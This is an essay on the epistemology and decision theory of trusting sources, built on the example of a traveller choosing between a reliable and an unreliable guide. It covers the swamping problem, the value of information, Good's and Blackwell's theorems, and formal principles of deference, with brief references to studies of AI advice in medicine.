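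If all four hold, a traveller who got a true answer will probably reach another fork and ask the same guide again. The better guide will probably give another true answer, and the weaker guide is less likely to.

In Olsson's own example, a traveller to Larissa has to pass three junctions. At the first, a local resident correctly says to go right and offers to come along for the rest of the journey. The traveller is better off if the resident really knows the area than if the first answer was a lucky guess. If the two guides are right 90% and 60% of the time on average, and mistakes at different junctions are independent, the better guide would get both remaining junctions right 81% of the time and the weaker guide 36% of the time. Olsson adds a friend who says at the first junction that the resident is right this time, but only by luck. The traveller would surely want to hear this, although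 it does not change which way to turn there.

The advantage of a reliable source depends on whether the recipient can find and recognise it again. A visitor who gets correct directions from a passer-by and never sees them again gains only the directions, however well the passer-by knows the city. The same is true if the passer-by is back on the same corner the next day but the visitor doesn't recognise them. The next question also has to be similar, since a guide's correct answer about a main road is much weaker evidence of their reliability on forest tracks than on other main roads.

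Some recipients never find out whether the advice was right. A bad mechanic's customer, for example, may see nothing wrong and keep going back, as a good mechanic's customer does. This doesn't undermine Goldman and Olsson's inequality. In *Kinds of Learning and the Likelihood of Future True Beliefs*, Olsson and Jönsson (2011) point out that the link between one reliably formed belief and later true ones would be even stronger if people kept their reliable methods no matter what. But such loyalty doesn't help the bad mechanic's customer, who sees no reason to leave.

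### Objections to the conditional probability solution

Pritchard objects that reliability adds value to the source rather than to the answer. A reliable coffee machine is worth more than an unreliable one because it will make good coffee tomorrow, but that doesn't make today's cup any better. Olsson grants that a true belief gains no value from having been reliably produced, but holds that the state of knowing, which includes how the person got the belief, is still more valuable than the state of merely believing truly. Whether this shows that knowledge is worth more than true belief depends on what one counts as part of a state. Either way, the answer "left" is worth no more when it comes from a reliable guide. The first traveller's advantage over the second is access to a better guide.

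Another objection that Olsson discusses supports Pritchard's diagnosis. By Goldman and Olsson's reasoning, a wrong answer from the better guide seems to be as good a sign of future true beliefs as a right one, because the guide will probably be right next time in either case. Olsson replies that a true belief also has value of its own, and that a traveller who ends up in a dead-end street is less likely to ask the same guide again. The second reply fails for recipients who never discover the mistake.

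Markus Werning objects that the first true belief is not a means to the later ones. Olsson agrees, but says it has indicator value, the value a thing has because it is a sign of something good. A favourable medical test result is good news because it indicates that the patient is healthy, though it doesn't make the patient healthy. In the same way, the better guide's first correct answer is a sign that the second will probably be right, though it doesn't cause the second to be right.

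Kvanvig (2010), in *Swamping Problem Redux*, objects that the solution depends on regularities that might not have held. For example, a person who is about to die will not face another fork. He thinks the value of knowledge should follow from its nature. Goldman and Olsson concede that knowledge only normally has extra value. They compare this to the claim that birds fly, which people accept even though birds with oil on their feathers don't. Pritchard agrees with them on this point. If the swamping argument works, knowledge is never better than true belief, so showing that it usually is better would answer the argument.

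In an earlier objection, Kvanvig imagined finding two accurate lists on the internet, one of places that sell chocolate and one of places that are likely to. He argued that someone who only wants chocolate gains nothing more by going to a place on both lists than by going to one on just the first. Olsson replies that the example leaves out the future usefulness of a reliable source, which his solution relies on. A reliable website about chocolate shops will be useful again when the person wants chocolate in another part of town.

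Joachim Horvath asks what would have been different if a person who knows something had only had a true belief. Suppose someone can see where a road goes. In the most similar situation in which they have a true belief without knowledge, their eyesight is probably just as good, but they asked an unreliable informant who happened to be right. Horvath concludes that their prospects of future true beliefs would be no worse. Olsson answers that people tend to repeat what has worked, so this person would probably ask the same informant again. This is a fair reply about people who have a regular source, but Horvath is right about someone who asks whoever is nearest, because a lucky answer from a less reliable guide doesn't make them less likely to meet a more reliable one later.

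The assumption about learning has attracted the most detailed criticism. In *Reliability and Future True Belief*, Jäger (2011) describes a hiker who has lost the map and correctly guesses which trail leads back to the valley. On the next hike, with a map and compass, the hiker won't guess again just because guessing worked before. Jäger argues that people return to a method because they believe it is reliable, so knowledge has its extra value only for people who have this belief. He and Wayne Davis have also questioned whether Goldman and Olsson's argument is valid.

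He also offers a counterexample in which a driver's fairly reliable navigation system is right at the first two crossroads and wrong at the next three. If the driver had thought the system was broken and guessed correctly at the first two, the driver would have bought a far better system at the next service station and got the other three right. In this case, using a reliable source at the start leads to fewer true beliefs later.

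Olsson and Jönsson reply that the driver who guesses and then buys a new system has changed methods without meeting a problem, contrary to the learning assumption. They then construct a case without this flaw, in which a driver puts up with a faulty device until it breaks and the insurance company replaces it with an excellent one. They think such cases don't matter, because their claim is statistical and the cases are rare. Jäger asks for the statistics. Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues have since argued, in *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem* (2023), that the four assumptions amount to an organism's being well adapted to its surroundings as a seeker of information. They acknowledge that knowledge has no extra value of this kind where the assumptions fail.

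Jäger ends with a traveller who relies on someone else's directions. If the traveller correctly believes that the directions are right, also believing that the guide arrived at them reliably has no further practical use. Jäger thinks that knowing the guide is reliable in general might be worth more. Requiring such knowledge seems too strict, since a customer who returns to a good mechanic out of habit gets good advice without ever having formed a view of the mechanic. But the requirement is right for anyone who has to choose between sources. If a traveller has had one true answer from each guide and must now pick one to take along, the better guide's reliability doesn't help him choose unless he has some sign of it.

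### Reliability as a sign of truth

The coffee drinker stops preferring one cup after learning that the two taste the same, even though the coffee hasn't changed. Brown builds his analysis on this observation. Philosophers often write that reliability stops mattering "once truth is in place". Brown takes this to mean that whoever is judging the belief knows that it is true. He points out that it can't simply mean that the belief is true, because the belief was true from the moment the person formed it.

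Before that, reliability has what he calls signatory value, which is essentially Olsson's indicator value. Shoppers choose yellow bananas over green ones, even if they like green better, because yellow is a sign of ripeness and they can't see through the skin. Someone who already knew which bananas were ripe wouldn't need to go by colour.

Brown puts this into a formula. Take a person with a fixed number n of beliefs. Let Vᵢ be the proposition that belief i is true, Rᵢ the proposition that a reliable process formed it, and Kᵢ the proposition that both hold. Someone else is evaluating these beliefs and may learn some proposition X about them. According to Brown's version of veritism, the value of X is

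u(X) = Σᵢ [p(Vᵢ | X) − p(Vᵢ)], summed over i = 1 to n.

The value of learning X is the amount by which it raises the expected number of true beliefs. If learning X doesn't change that number, it has no value.

If the person has only one belief, knowledge is worth no more than true belief. Learning V₁ raises the probability that the belief is true to 1, the maximum, so u(K₁) = u(V₁). Suppose a traveller was equally likely to meet either guide and has believed the answer. The chance that it is true is 75%. Learning that it came from the better guide raises this to 90%, so the news is worth 0.15. Learning that the answer is true is worth 0.25, and also learning that it came from the better guide adds nothing to this.

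With a second belief the result changes. Brown assumes that the second belief is more likely to be reliably formed if the first was, and more likely to be true if it is reliably formed. He compares an examiner who knows that two students both got the first question right, and that one of them used a sound method. The examiner will expect more from that student on the second question. These are the figures if the same guide, whichever it is, answers at two forks:

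| What the evaluator learns | Value with one fork | Value with two forks |
|---|---|---|
| The answers come from the better guide | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| The first answer is true | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| The first answer is true and comes from the better guide | 0.25 | 0.40 |

In the two-fork column, a true first answer is worth slightly more than before, because it raises the chance that the guide is the better one from 50% to 60%, and so the chance of a true second answer from 75% to 78%. Learning that the guide is the better one adds a further 0.12. So knowledge is worth more than true belief here even if truth is all that matters, as Goldman and Olsson claimed. Someone with two forks ahead even has slightly more reason to be pleased at hearing that the guide is the better one than at hearing that the first answer is right.

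If the evaluator learns that all of the beliefs are true, the advantage disappears again. With two forks, the expected number of true beliefs rises from 1.5 to 2, whichever guide gave the answers. Brown imagines two dead people, Dee and Dum, who held exactly the same beliefs throughout their lives, all of them true. Dee used an impeccably reliable method and Dum consulted an astrologer. By the formula, their lives were equally good from the point of view of inquiry, but Brown expects many people to feel that Dee's was better. He concludes that Goldman and Olsson have explained why a single piece of knowledge is better than a single true belief, but not why knowing everything would be better than being right about everything.

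Asking whether a correct answer is worth more when it comes from a good source assumes that the answer is correct, which people who cannot check the advice don't yet know. A shepherd who knows the valley can hear both guides say "left" and see that neither answer is worth more than the other, but the traveller can't see this until after walking the road. Isaac Levi objects to the whole problem on similar grounds, since nobody ever has to choose between knowing something and merely believing it truly. Olsson concedes that people cannot coherently regard one of their own beliefs as true and also as having no reliable basis.

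The swamping argument can therefore be sound for the shepherd without giving the traveller a reason to be indifferent between guides. How long a source's reliability matters to the recipient depends on when, if ever, the recipient learns whether the advice was correct. Once the traveller reaches the town and learns the truth, the guide's reliability matters only for other forks. A customer who will never find out whether the car needed the new part can keep using the mechanic's reliability as evidence about that repair.

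This way of thinking also helps with a puzzle that J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis have raised about line 3 of the argument. They reason that if a means to truth adds nothing to a belief that is already true, it also adds nothing to a belief that is already false. Since every belief is one or the other, features that both true and false beliefs can have, such as justification, would never add value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several replies. On Brown's approach, the mistake is to consider the two cases separately when the recipient does not know which one is actual.

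However, a source's reliability is useful as a sign of truth only to someone who can recognise it. A traveller who cannot tell which guide is better should be equally pleased with either guide's answer, and 75% confident in it, even though the better guide's answer is more likely to be true.

### Luck, credit and final value

Other philosophers have looked for a value that remains even when everyone knows the belief is true. *A novel Process Reliabilist response to the Swamping Problem* (Goldberg 2023) appeals to the modal properties of reliably formed beliefs, meaning facts about what could or would have happened. Goldberg argues that people who think truth is the only basic good in inquiry can accept this answer.

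The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two standard examples of modal conditions. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false, and safe if the person would hold it only if it were true. Fricker's test for a trustworthy speaker has a similar form.

The two travellers do differ in these terms. If the town had been down the right-hand road, the better guide would probably have said "right", but the weaker guide might well still have said "left". This does not obviously make the first traveller's belief more valuable. A reliable coffee machine could not easily have made a bad cup either, but few coffee drinkers would pay extra for its cup after tasting an equally good one from an unreliable machine. A modal account has to explain why beliefs are different. After reaching the town, the second traveller has a good reason to choose another guide next time,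 but seems to have no reason to regret the answer.

Virtue epistemologists give a different answer, explaining knowledge in terms of a person's intellectual abilities. Wayne Riggs, John Greco and Ernest Sosa hold that people who know something deserve credit for getting it right. In Riggs's example, Maude has an Olympic gold medal because she won it, while Martin found his on a walk in the woods. Sosa compares an archer who hits the target through skill with one whose arrow hits it because of a gust of wind. On this view, a true belief reached through ability is an achievement, and achievements are worth more than lucky successes.

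This works better for people who find things out for themselves than for people who ask. The guide who remembers the road is like the skilled archer. The traveller has done little more than believe the guide, and so is closer to Martin than to Maude. A traveller who asked around in the village and chose the guide with the better record deserves some credit. But a traveller who asked the first person at the fork deserves no more credit for a true belief that came from the better guide than for one that came from the weaker guide, because any achievement in the better guide's answer is the guide's own.

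Goldman and Olsson add that credit and knowledge don't always go together, even when people reason for themselves. In Gettier's example, Smith would have reasoned in the same way if Jones really had owned a Ford, so he deserves the same credit either way. But he would have knowledge only if Jones owned one. They also reject Zagzebski's version of the view, on which this credit requires a love of truth. A dog that remembers where it buried a bone knows where the bone is without being motivated by love of truth.

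A true belief might also have final value because it came from a reliable source. Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, and it can depend on the thing's history. The usual example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which people value more than an exact copy, and not because it is more useful.

Goldman, who prefers this approach to the conditional probability solution, suggests that people first value reliable processes because they lead to true beliefs. Over time, people come to value these processes in their own right, as they value good motives and not only the good actions that result. Goldman and Olsson call this value autonomization. They admit that it doesn't always happen. For example, people don't think relief from a headache is better when it comes from an aspirin than when the pain simply stops.

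Pritchard replies that misers come to value money for its own sake and are mistaken to do so. Kvanvig likewise objects that this account confuses what people value with what is valuable. Pritchard thinks the comparison with motives fails too, because moral goodness is good from any point of view, while a true belief may be good only from the point of view of inquiry.

We can test the idea with two patients whose doctors never gave them a wrong diagnosis. One doctor examined the patient each time, while the other made up every diagnosis and was always lucky. Many people would rather have been the first patient, just as they would rather have been Dee. But the second doctor also deceived the patient and risked the patient's health, which is enough to explain the preference. It is much harder to care which source one had if the sources are two thermometers that showed the right temperature every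 day of their owners' lives, one because it worked and the other by coincidence.

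## What reliability is worth before anyone knows whether the answer is right

A traveller at the fork has to decide whether to act on a guide's answer that may be false. How much the guide's reliability matters depends on what the traveller stands to gain or lose. Suppose reaching the town is worth 100, taking the wrong road 0, and staying at the inn 70. Without advice, the traveller thinks each road is equally likely to lead to the town. Picking one at random would then be worth 50 on average, so the traveller should stay at the inn.

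### Deciding whether to follow a guide

Let p be the traveller's initial probability that left is correct, and let r be the guide's reliability, which we assume is the same whichever road is correct. The guide might say "left" because left is correct and the guide is right, which has probability pr. Or the guide might say it because left is wrong and the guide is mistaken, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − r). Bayes' rule then gives

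P(left is correct | the guide says "left") = pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)].

If p is 0.5, this is simply r. The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after the advice = odds before the advice × r / (1 − r).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio of the advice, which is the probability that the guide would say "left" if left were correct, divided by the probability that the guide would say "left" if left were wrong. The ratio is 9 for the guide who is right 90% of the time and 1.5 for the guide who is right 60% of the time. Advice from someone who is right half the time has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds.

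If left is correct with probability q, going left is worth 100q on average. This is more than 70 only if q is above 0.7, so the traveller should follow a guide only if the guide's answer is more than 70% likely to be right. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's model of medical decisions, which has the same form. In it, a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease is above the point at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility.

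Following the 90% guide is worth 90, which is 20 more than staying at the inn. Following the 60% guide is worth 60, so the traveller should ignore that guide and stay at the inn for 70. If both guides would correctly say "left", a traveller who knows the guides' records will get 100 after asking the better guide, but will ignore the weaker guide's equally true answer and get only 70.

Travellers can also misjudge their guides. One who takes the 90% guide for a 60% guide stays at the inn and gets 70 instead of an average of 90, a loss of 20. One who takes the 60% guide for a 90% guide sets off and gets an average of 60 instead of 70, a loss of 10. Distrust leads to the larger loss here only because of the payoffs. If taking the wrong road meant losing 100, following the better guide would be worth 80 on average and following the weaker one 20. A traveller would then lose 10 by distrusting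 the better guide and 50 by trusting the weaker one.

The distrustful traveller still does no worse than someone with no guide, because both stay at the inn, but the trusting traveller does worse. Whitmeyer (2023) describes a general version of this difference in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*. People who react too weakly to information, so that their new probability falls between the old one and the correct one, never do worse on average than they would have without it. For people who overreact, there is always some decision in which the information does more harm than good, and there is no limit to how large the net harm can be.

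### Learning which guide it is

Often the traveller doesn't know which guide is speaking. If the two guides are equally likely, the answer has a 75% chance of being right, so the traveller should follow it and will get 75 on average.

Suppose an innkeeper offers to identify the guide. Half the time it is the better guide, and the traveller goes and gets 90 on average. The other half of the time it is the weaker guide, and the traveller stays and gets 70. The average is 80, so the information is worth 5. The whole gain comes from learning that the guide is the weaker one, which lets the traveller avoid a journey worth 10 less than a night at the inn. A traveller who hears that the guide is the better one goes, as they would have anyway. If staying at the inn were worth only 50, the traveller would follow either guide, and the information would be worth nothing.

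People easily confuse the value of an outcome, the value of a policy and the value of knowing how reliable a source is. Reaching the town is worth 100, whichever guide the traveller asked. The policy of following the guide is worth 90 with the better guide and 60 with the weaker one, because some journeys go wrong. Knowing which guide one has is worth 5 to a traveller who would otherwise have to guess. The swamping argument is about outcomes, whereas reliability is valuable as a sign of truth until the truth is known, as Brown puts it. The value of a policy also depends on the decision. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) use the word "deference" only for a preference to let the source's opinions settle every decision.

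### Good decisions with bad outcomes

A traveller who follows the better guide will take the wrong road one time in ten. Those wrong turns are bad luck, because following that guide was still the best choice given what the traveller knew. Following the weaker guide is a poor decision even when the traveller reaches the town.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of the people who have it. The students' average rating was 0.85 when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the patient died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of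 whom saw only one outcome. They found a larger effect, even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence, though. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can suggest a bad decision when we don't know what the decision-maker knew. People can also learn about the odds in similar situations from an outcome. If the traveller is sure that the guide is right 90% of the time, one wrong answer shouldn't change that view. But if the guide was equally likely to be one who is right 90% of the time or one who is right 60% of the time, a wrong answer lowers the chance that it is the better guide from 50% to 20%. The next answer then has only a 66% chance of being right, so the traveller should stay at the inn at the next fork, even though it was right to follow the guide at the first.

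### What a check would add

If a shepherd who knows the valley offered to check the guide's answer for nothing, the traveller would always reach the town and get 100. The check is worth the difference between this and what the traveller would have got without it:

| Guide | Value of following | Value of the best decision | Added by a free, perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be right 90% of the time | 90 | 90 | 10 |
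| Known to be right 60% of the time | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| Equally likely to be either | 75 | 75 | 25 |

With the better guide, the check changes the traveller's decision only in the 10% of cases where the guide is wrong. With the weaker guide, the traveller would have stayed at the inn, so the check adds 30 every time. Once a guide is reliable enough to follow, each extra percentage point of reliability lowers the value of checking by 1, because there are fewer mistakes to catch. If a check costs 20, the traveller should pay for one when using the weaker guide but not the better one. People who don't check a good source's answers may therefore be acting sensibly, if they have reason to think the source is good.

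Most real checks can be wrong too. Suppose the traveller can ask a second person, who is right 75% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of the guide's. If this person contradicts the better guide, the guide's answer is still 75% likely to be right. The traveller would follow the guide whatever the second person said, so there is no point in asking. With the weaker guide, agreement raises the probability that the guide is right to 82%, which is enough to set off. If the two disagree, neither road is more than 70% likely to be right. The second opinion is worth 6.5 to a traveller with the weaker guide.

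*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that must decide whether to act on stored information. An imperfect check is worthless if an error would do so little harm that the agent would act even after a bad result, or so much harm that it would hold back even after a good one. A perfect check stays useful however great the harm, because a good result removes the risk.

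Advice can also affect how much checking people do. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a person who receives AI advice and then decides how much more information to gather. If there are only two possibilities, as at the fork, the advice never makes the final decision worse on average, but with three it can. In the paper's example, a treatment greatly helps patients with a severe condition, slightly helps low-risk patients and harms a third group. Advice can leave the doctor sure enough to stop ordering tests that would have improved the decision. The doctor may still be better off because she saves the time and effort of testing, but the paper doesn't count that saving when it measures the quality of the decision. Presumably, a patient who doesn't share in the saving wouldn't count it either.

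### Surprising advice

Suppose the traveller has an old map that suggests going right, and so gives left only a 20% chance of being correct. The odds on left are 1 to 4. If the better guide says "left", the odds rise to 9 to 4, or a probability of 0.69. This is just below 0.7, so the traveller should stay at the inn. The guide would have to be right at least 90.3% of the time to make going left worthwhile.

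The advice is still useful, because without it the traveller would have taken the right-hand road, which now has only a 31% chance of being correct. If the guide had said "right", the traveller could have been 97% sure. The guide is correct at 90% of such forks overall, but at only 69% of those where the guide says "left".

This calculation assumes that the guide makes mistakes equally often whichever road is correct, but some sources take more care with some answers than with others. A doctor who diagnoses a very rare disease only after ruling out everything else deserves more confidence in that diagnosis than the doctor's overall record justifies.

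### When free information can't hurt

The weaker guide's advice was worth nothing to the traveller, but its value wasn't negative, because the traveller could ignore it. I. J. Good proved more generally in 1967 that if information is free, the expected utility of getting it before choosing is at least as high as that of choosing without it, and higher if some possible piece of information would change the choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note he never published.

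The better guide's advice illustrates the proof. As before, each road is equally likely to be the right one. Each figure below is an action's payoff multiplied by the probability that the guide gives a particular answer and the action earns that payoff.

| Action | Guide says "left" | Guide says "right" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Go right | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Stay at the inn | 35 | 35 | 70 |

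A traveller without advice has to choose one row, and the best total is 70. A traveller with advice can choose the best action in each column and get 45 + 45 = 90. Choosing column by column can never give less than the best single row. In symbols, let the Hᵢ be the possible facts, the Eₖ the possible messages and uᵢⱼ the utility of action j if Hᵢ is true. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ)P(Eₖ | Hᵢ)uᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ)P(Eₖ | Hᵢ)uᵢⱼ.

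With the weaker guide, staying at the inn is the best action in both columns, so the two sides are equal.

A source that is worthless alone may still be useful to somebody who has other information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the value of an AI system's advice by itself from its marginal value, meaning what it adds to what the person already knows. The weaker guide adds nothing to the traveller's initial knowledge. But if the traveller has already asked the person who is right 75% of the time, asking the weaker guide as well raises what the traveller can expect from 75 to 76.5. Advice that repeats what the person already knows can also have high value by itself but little marginal value.

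In *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell 1951), David Blackwell showed that one source is at least as useful as another for every decision, whatever the payoffs, if adding random errors to the first source's messages could reproduce the second's. He also proved the converse for cases with only two possible states of the world. The better guide meets this condition, because reversing 37.5% of its answers at random would make them right exactly 60% of the time, like the weaker guide's. So nobody who uses advice properly should prefer the weaker guide, although the two are equally useful for some decisions.

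### When the conditions fail

Good's result depends on several assumptions, which Skyrms (1990) sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. Getting the information must not change the relevant facts, as it does in a film Skyrms recalls, where Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. People must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. The theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which values an action partly for what it indicates about facts it can't change.

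Another difficulty arises if the recipient cannot put a number on the source's reliability. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to people with imprecise probabilities, given some plausible theories of how they should decide. Suppose the traveller knows only that the guide is right between 30% and 90% of the time. The probability that left is correct was exactly 50% before the advice, but after hearing "left", the traveller can only place it between 30% and 90%.

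In practice, people often misuse information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but did not improve their assessments on average. They made assessments better when the AI system was highly confident and worse when it was uncertain. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. According to Agarwal and colleagues, treating the predictions as independent could have made the advice harmful, but giving them too little weight could not have done so alone, which fits Whitmeyer's point about reacting too weakly.

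A traveller can make the second error after asking three people who are each right 60% of the time. If all three say "left" and their mistakes are independent, the chance that left is correct is 77%, and the traveller should go. But if all three are relying on the same map, the chance is still 60%, and a traveller who overlooks this will give up a night at the inn worth 70 for a journey worth 60.

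### Unequal stakes and rare, severe errors

How sure a recipient needs to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. They want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Diagnostic advice of the same reliability could therefore be enough to justify treating malaria but not giving chemotherapy.

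When some mistakes are worse than others, average reliability can be a poor guide to which source is better. Baron and Hershey describe two tests for telling apart diseases A and B, which are equally common. The first correctly identifies 92% of patients with A and 80% of those with B, an average of 86%. The second identifies 86% and 98%, an average of 92%. Treatment always cures A but cures B only a third of the time, so missing A loses three times as many cures as missing B. With either test, wrong diagnoses lose about 7.3 cures per 100 patients, so the two are equally good. If missing A were more than three times as harmful as missing B, the first test would be better despite its lower average.

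Rare disasters can matter even more. Suppose one in ten of the 90% guide's mistakes sends the traveller over a rotten bridge, an outcome worth −3,000 to the traveller. In 100 journeys, 90 would be worth 100 each, nine would be worth nothing and one would lose 3,000, for an average of 60. The traveller would then do better to stay at the inn, or to follow a guide who is right only 80% of the time but never makes that mistake. The danger may not show up in the guide's track record. If one answer in 100 leads to the bridge, a record of 100 answers has a 37% chance of including no such case.

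Doing nothing is not always a safe alternative, however. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of medical cases, depending on the AI model. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. By this measure even the worst model was safer than doing nothing, though many patients could see a doctor instead. Most of the severe errors were failures to recommend something appropriate, so a patient could check every recommendation in such an answer and find nothing wrong.

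A source's stated confidence also doesn't necessarily show which errors are severe. *ELICITED* (2026) tested how well AI models judge the urgency of medical cases, and found that the models' ranking changed depending on how large an error had to be to count. In the most serious errors, a model gave one of the two lowest urgency ratings to a patient whose records showed one of the two highest. For most models with enough of these errors to compare, confidence was about as high as on correct answers, or higher. Someone who checked only the answers a model was unsure about could easily miss these errors.

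## When to let a source's judgement replace one's own

Philosophers disagree about what deference involves and when it is reasonable to let a source's opinion determine one's own. Some have tried to define deference with probabilities, which suits sources that say how likely something is, such as weather forecasters.

### Experts who doubt their own expertise

The simplest principle is Reflection. Let π stand for the recipient's probabilities and P for the source's, whatever those turn out to be. The recipient defers if, for every proposition q and every set of opinions ρ that the source might have,

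π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q).

In words, a recipient who learns the source's opinions adopts them. If the forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, so does the recipient.

Reflection fails for sources that are unsure of their own expertise. Dorst and colleagues call such sources modest. Suppose a traveller wants to defer to whichever of two sisters knows the valley better, but doesn't know which one that is. The elder is 70% sure that she knows it better, and the younger is 60% sure that she herself does. If the traveller supposes that the elder is the better guide, he must be certain of it under that supposition. But Reflection requires him to adopt the better guide's opinions, and so to be only 70% sure. He can't be both, so nobody can consistently follow Reflection while allowing that the expert might be modest. This would rule out deferring to a good doctor who suspects that a colleague is better.

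Several philosophers, including Ned Hall, David Lewis and Adam Elga, have proposed a repair called New Reflection:

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | P = ρ).

Here the recipient adopts the opinions that the source would have after learning that it is the expert. The elder sister would go from 70% confidence to certainty if she learned that she was the better guide, so the contradiction disappears. This change makes sense because the traveller is supposing that the elder sister is the better guide, which is information she lacked.

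However, New Reflection puts almost no limits on what the recipient can think of the source's actual opinions. Suppose instead that each sister is 80% sure that the other knows the valley better. The better guide is then 80% sure that her sister is better. A traveller who thinks each sister equally likely to be the better guide still satisfies New Reflection, because the traveller and the better guide would both be certain who is better if they learned it.

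Now somebody offers the traveller an even bet of one coin on which sister is the better guide. If the traveller lets the better guide place the bet, that guide will bet on her sister and lose. The traveller would break even on average by picking a sister at random. Dorst and colleagues use a two-world example with these figures. They conclude that satisfying New Reflection isn't enough for deference, since it allows a person to defer to a source they know to be mistaken.

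### Preferring that the source decide

Their alternative starts from the bet. A recipient defers to a source, they propose, if the recipient would rather have any decision made with the source's probabilities than with the recipient's own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. Let S be the policy of always taking whichever option looks best by the source's probabilities, and let Eπ be the average result that the recipient expects. The principle, which they call Value, is that for every decision and every option O in it,

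Eπ(S) ≥ Eπ(O).

The recipient has to choose whether to delegate before hearing what the source thinks. Delegating means judging how likely each outcome is by the source's beliefs and how much it matters by the recipient's interests, since the payoffs are the recipient's own.

The original pair of sisters passes this test for a traveller who thinks the two equally likely to be the better guide, because whichever sister is better bets on herself. Dorst and colleagues also work out which sources can pass. When there are only two possibilities, as here, the elder's confidence that she is better must lie between her sister's confidence that the elder is better and the 100% she would have if she learned that she was. In the original version, her 70% lies between 40% and 100%. In the second version, her 20% is below her sister's 80%. The traveller's own probability must also lie between the sisters'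 probabilities. A traveller who is 90% sure that the elder is better shouldn't delegate bets on the question, because neither sister is ever that sure.

Value is awkward to apply, since it covers every possible decision. In an earlier paper, *Evidence*, Dorst proposed a principle called Trust, which directly compares the two sets of opinions. Its simplest form is

π(q | P(q) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Under Trust, a recipient who learns that the source is at least 70% confident of something becomes at least 70% confident too. Dorst conjectured that a version of Trust that also covers conditional probabilities was equivalent to Value.

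Dorst and his colleagues then used a computer to find a counterexample, in which the recipient trusts the source about every proposition, in his sense, but should not let the source decide whether to take a gamble. The recipient gives three possibilities probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. The gamble pays 29 in the first case and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third, so the recipient expects to lose 0.26 by taking it. The source might hold any of three sets of opinions, and would take the gamble under all of them.

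The solution is to include estimates of quantities, such as the profit from a gamble or the amount of rain tomorrow. Let E(X) be the source's estimate of a quantity X. The recipient totally trusts the source if, for every X and every threshold t,

Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Total Trust means that if the recipient learns that the source's estimate is at least t, the recipient's own estimate becomes at least t, and likewise for "at most". Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust and Value are equivalent when the number of possibilities is finite.

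One half of the proof shows that any failure of Total Trust leads to a decision that the recipient wouldn't want the source to make. For example, suppose Total Trust fails because the recipient expects a gamble to be worth only 50, given that the source values it at 60 or more. Suppose also that the source must choose between the gamble and a sure 59, and never values the gamble at between 59 and 60. The source will then take the gamble only when valuing it at 60 or more. In those cases the recipient expects the gamble to be worth 50, and would rather have the 59.

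### Expecting the source to be more accurate

Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the source's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy, unless the recipient is sure that the two estimates are the same. A measure is reasonable in this sense if people always expect their own estimate to score better on it than any other particular estimate. The Brier score meets this condition, but the plain distance between a probability and the outcome doesn't, because someone who is 70% sure would expect a better score by claiming to be certain.

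Choosing an estimate is a decision, judged by accuracy. Someone who would let the source make every decision would therefore let it choose the estimate, and so must expect its estimates to be at least as accurate as their own. A reasonable measure of accuracy can give nearly all its weight to whether an estimate falls on the right side of some line, such as the line between a profitable gamble and an unprofitable one. Conversely, then, a recipient who expects the source to do better on every such measure would trust it with every such gamble.

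Expecting the source to do better on one measure of accuracy, rather than on every measure, does not guarantee Total Trust. In another example from Dorst and colleagues, a recipient expects the source to have a better Brier score on every proposition. Yet on learning that the source is at least 90% sure of a certain proposition, the recipient becomes only 80% sure of it. A recipient who needed to be 85% sure before acting shouldn't let this source decide. Some philosophers think the Brier score is the only correct measure of accuracy. If they are right, expecting the source to be more accurate is not enough for Total Trust.

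### A forecaster who says 75%

Few sources deserve deference about everything. Dorst and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, whom people should believe about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. They therefore also define each principle for a single question. If a source is certain of its own expertise, anyone who defers to it about everything under Value must also satisfy Reflection, but someone who defers to it about only one question need not.

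*Local Trust*, a post based on their paper, illustrates this with Alice, who forecasts rain. Over 60 days, the recipient's expectations about her come to these figures:

| Alice's forecast | Days | Rainy days | Recipient's probability of rain after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 75% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 25% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 0% | 12 | 0 | 0% |

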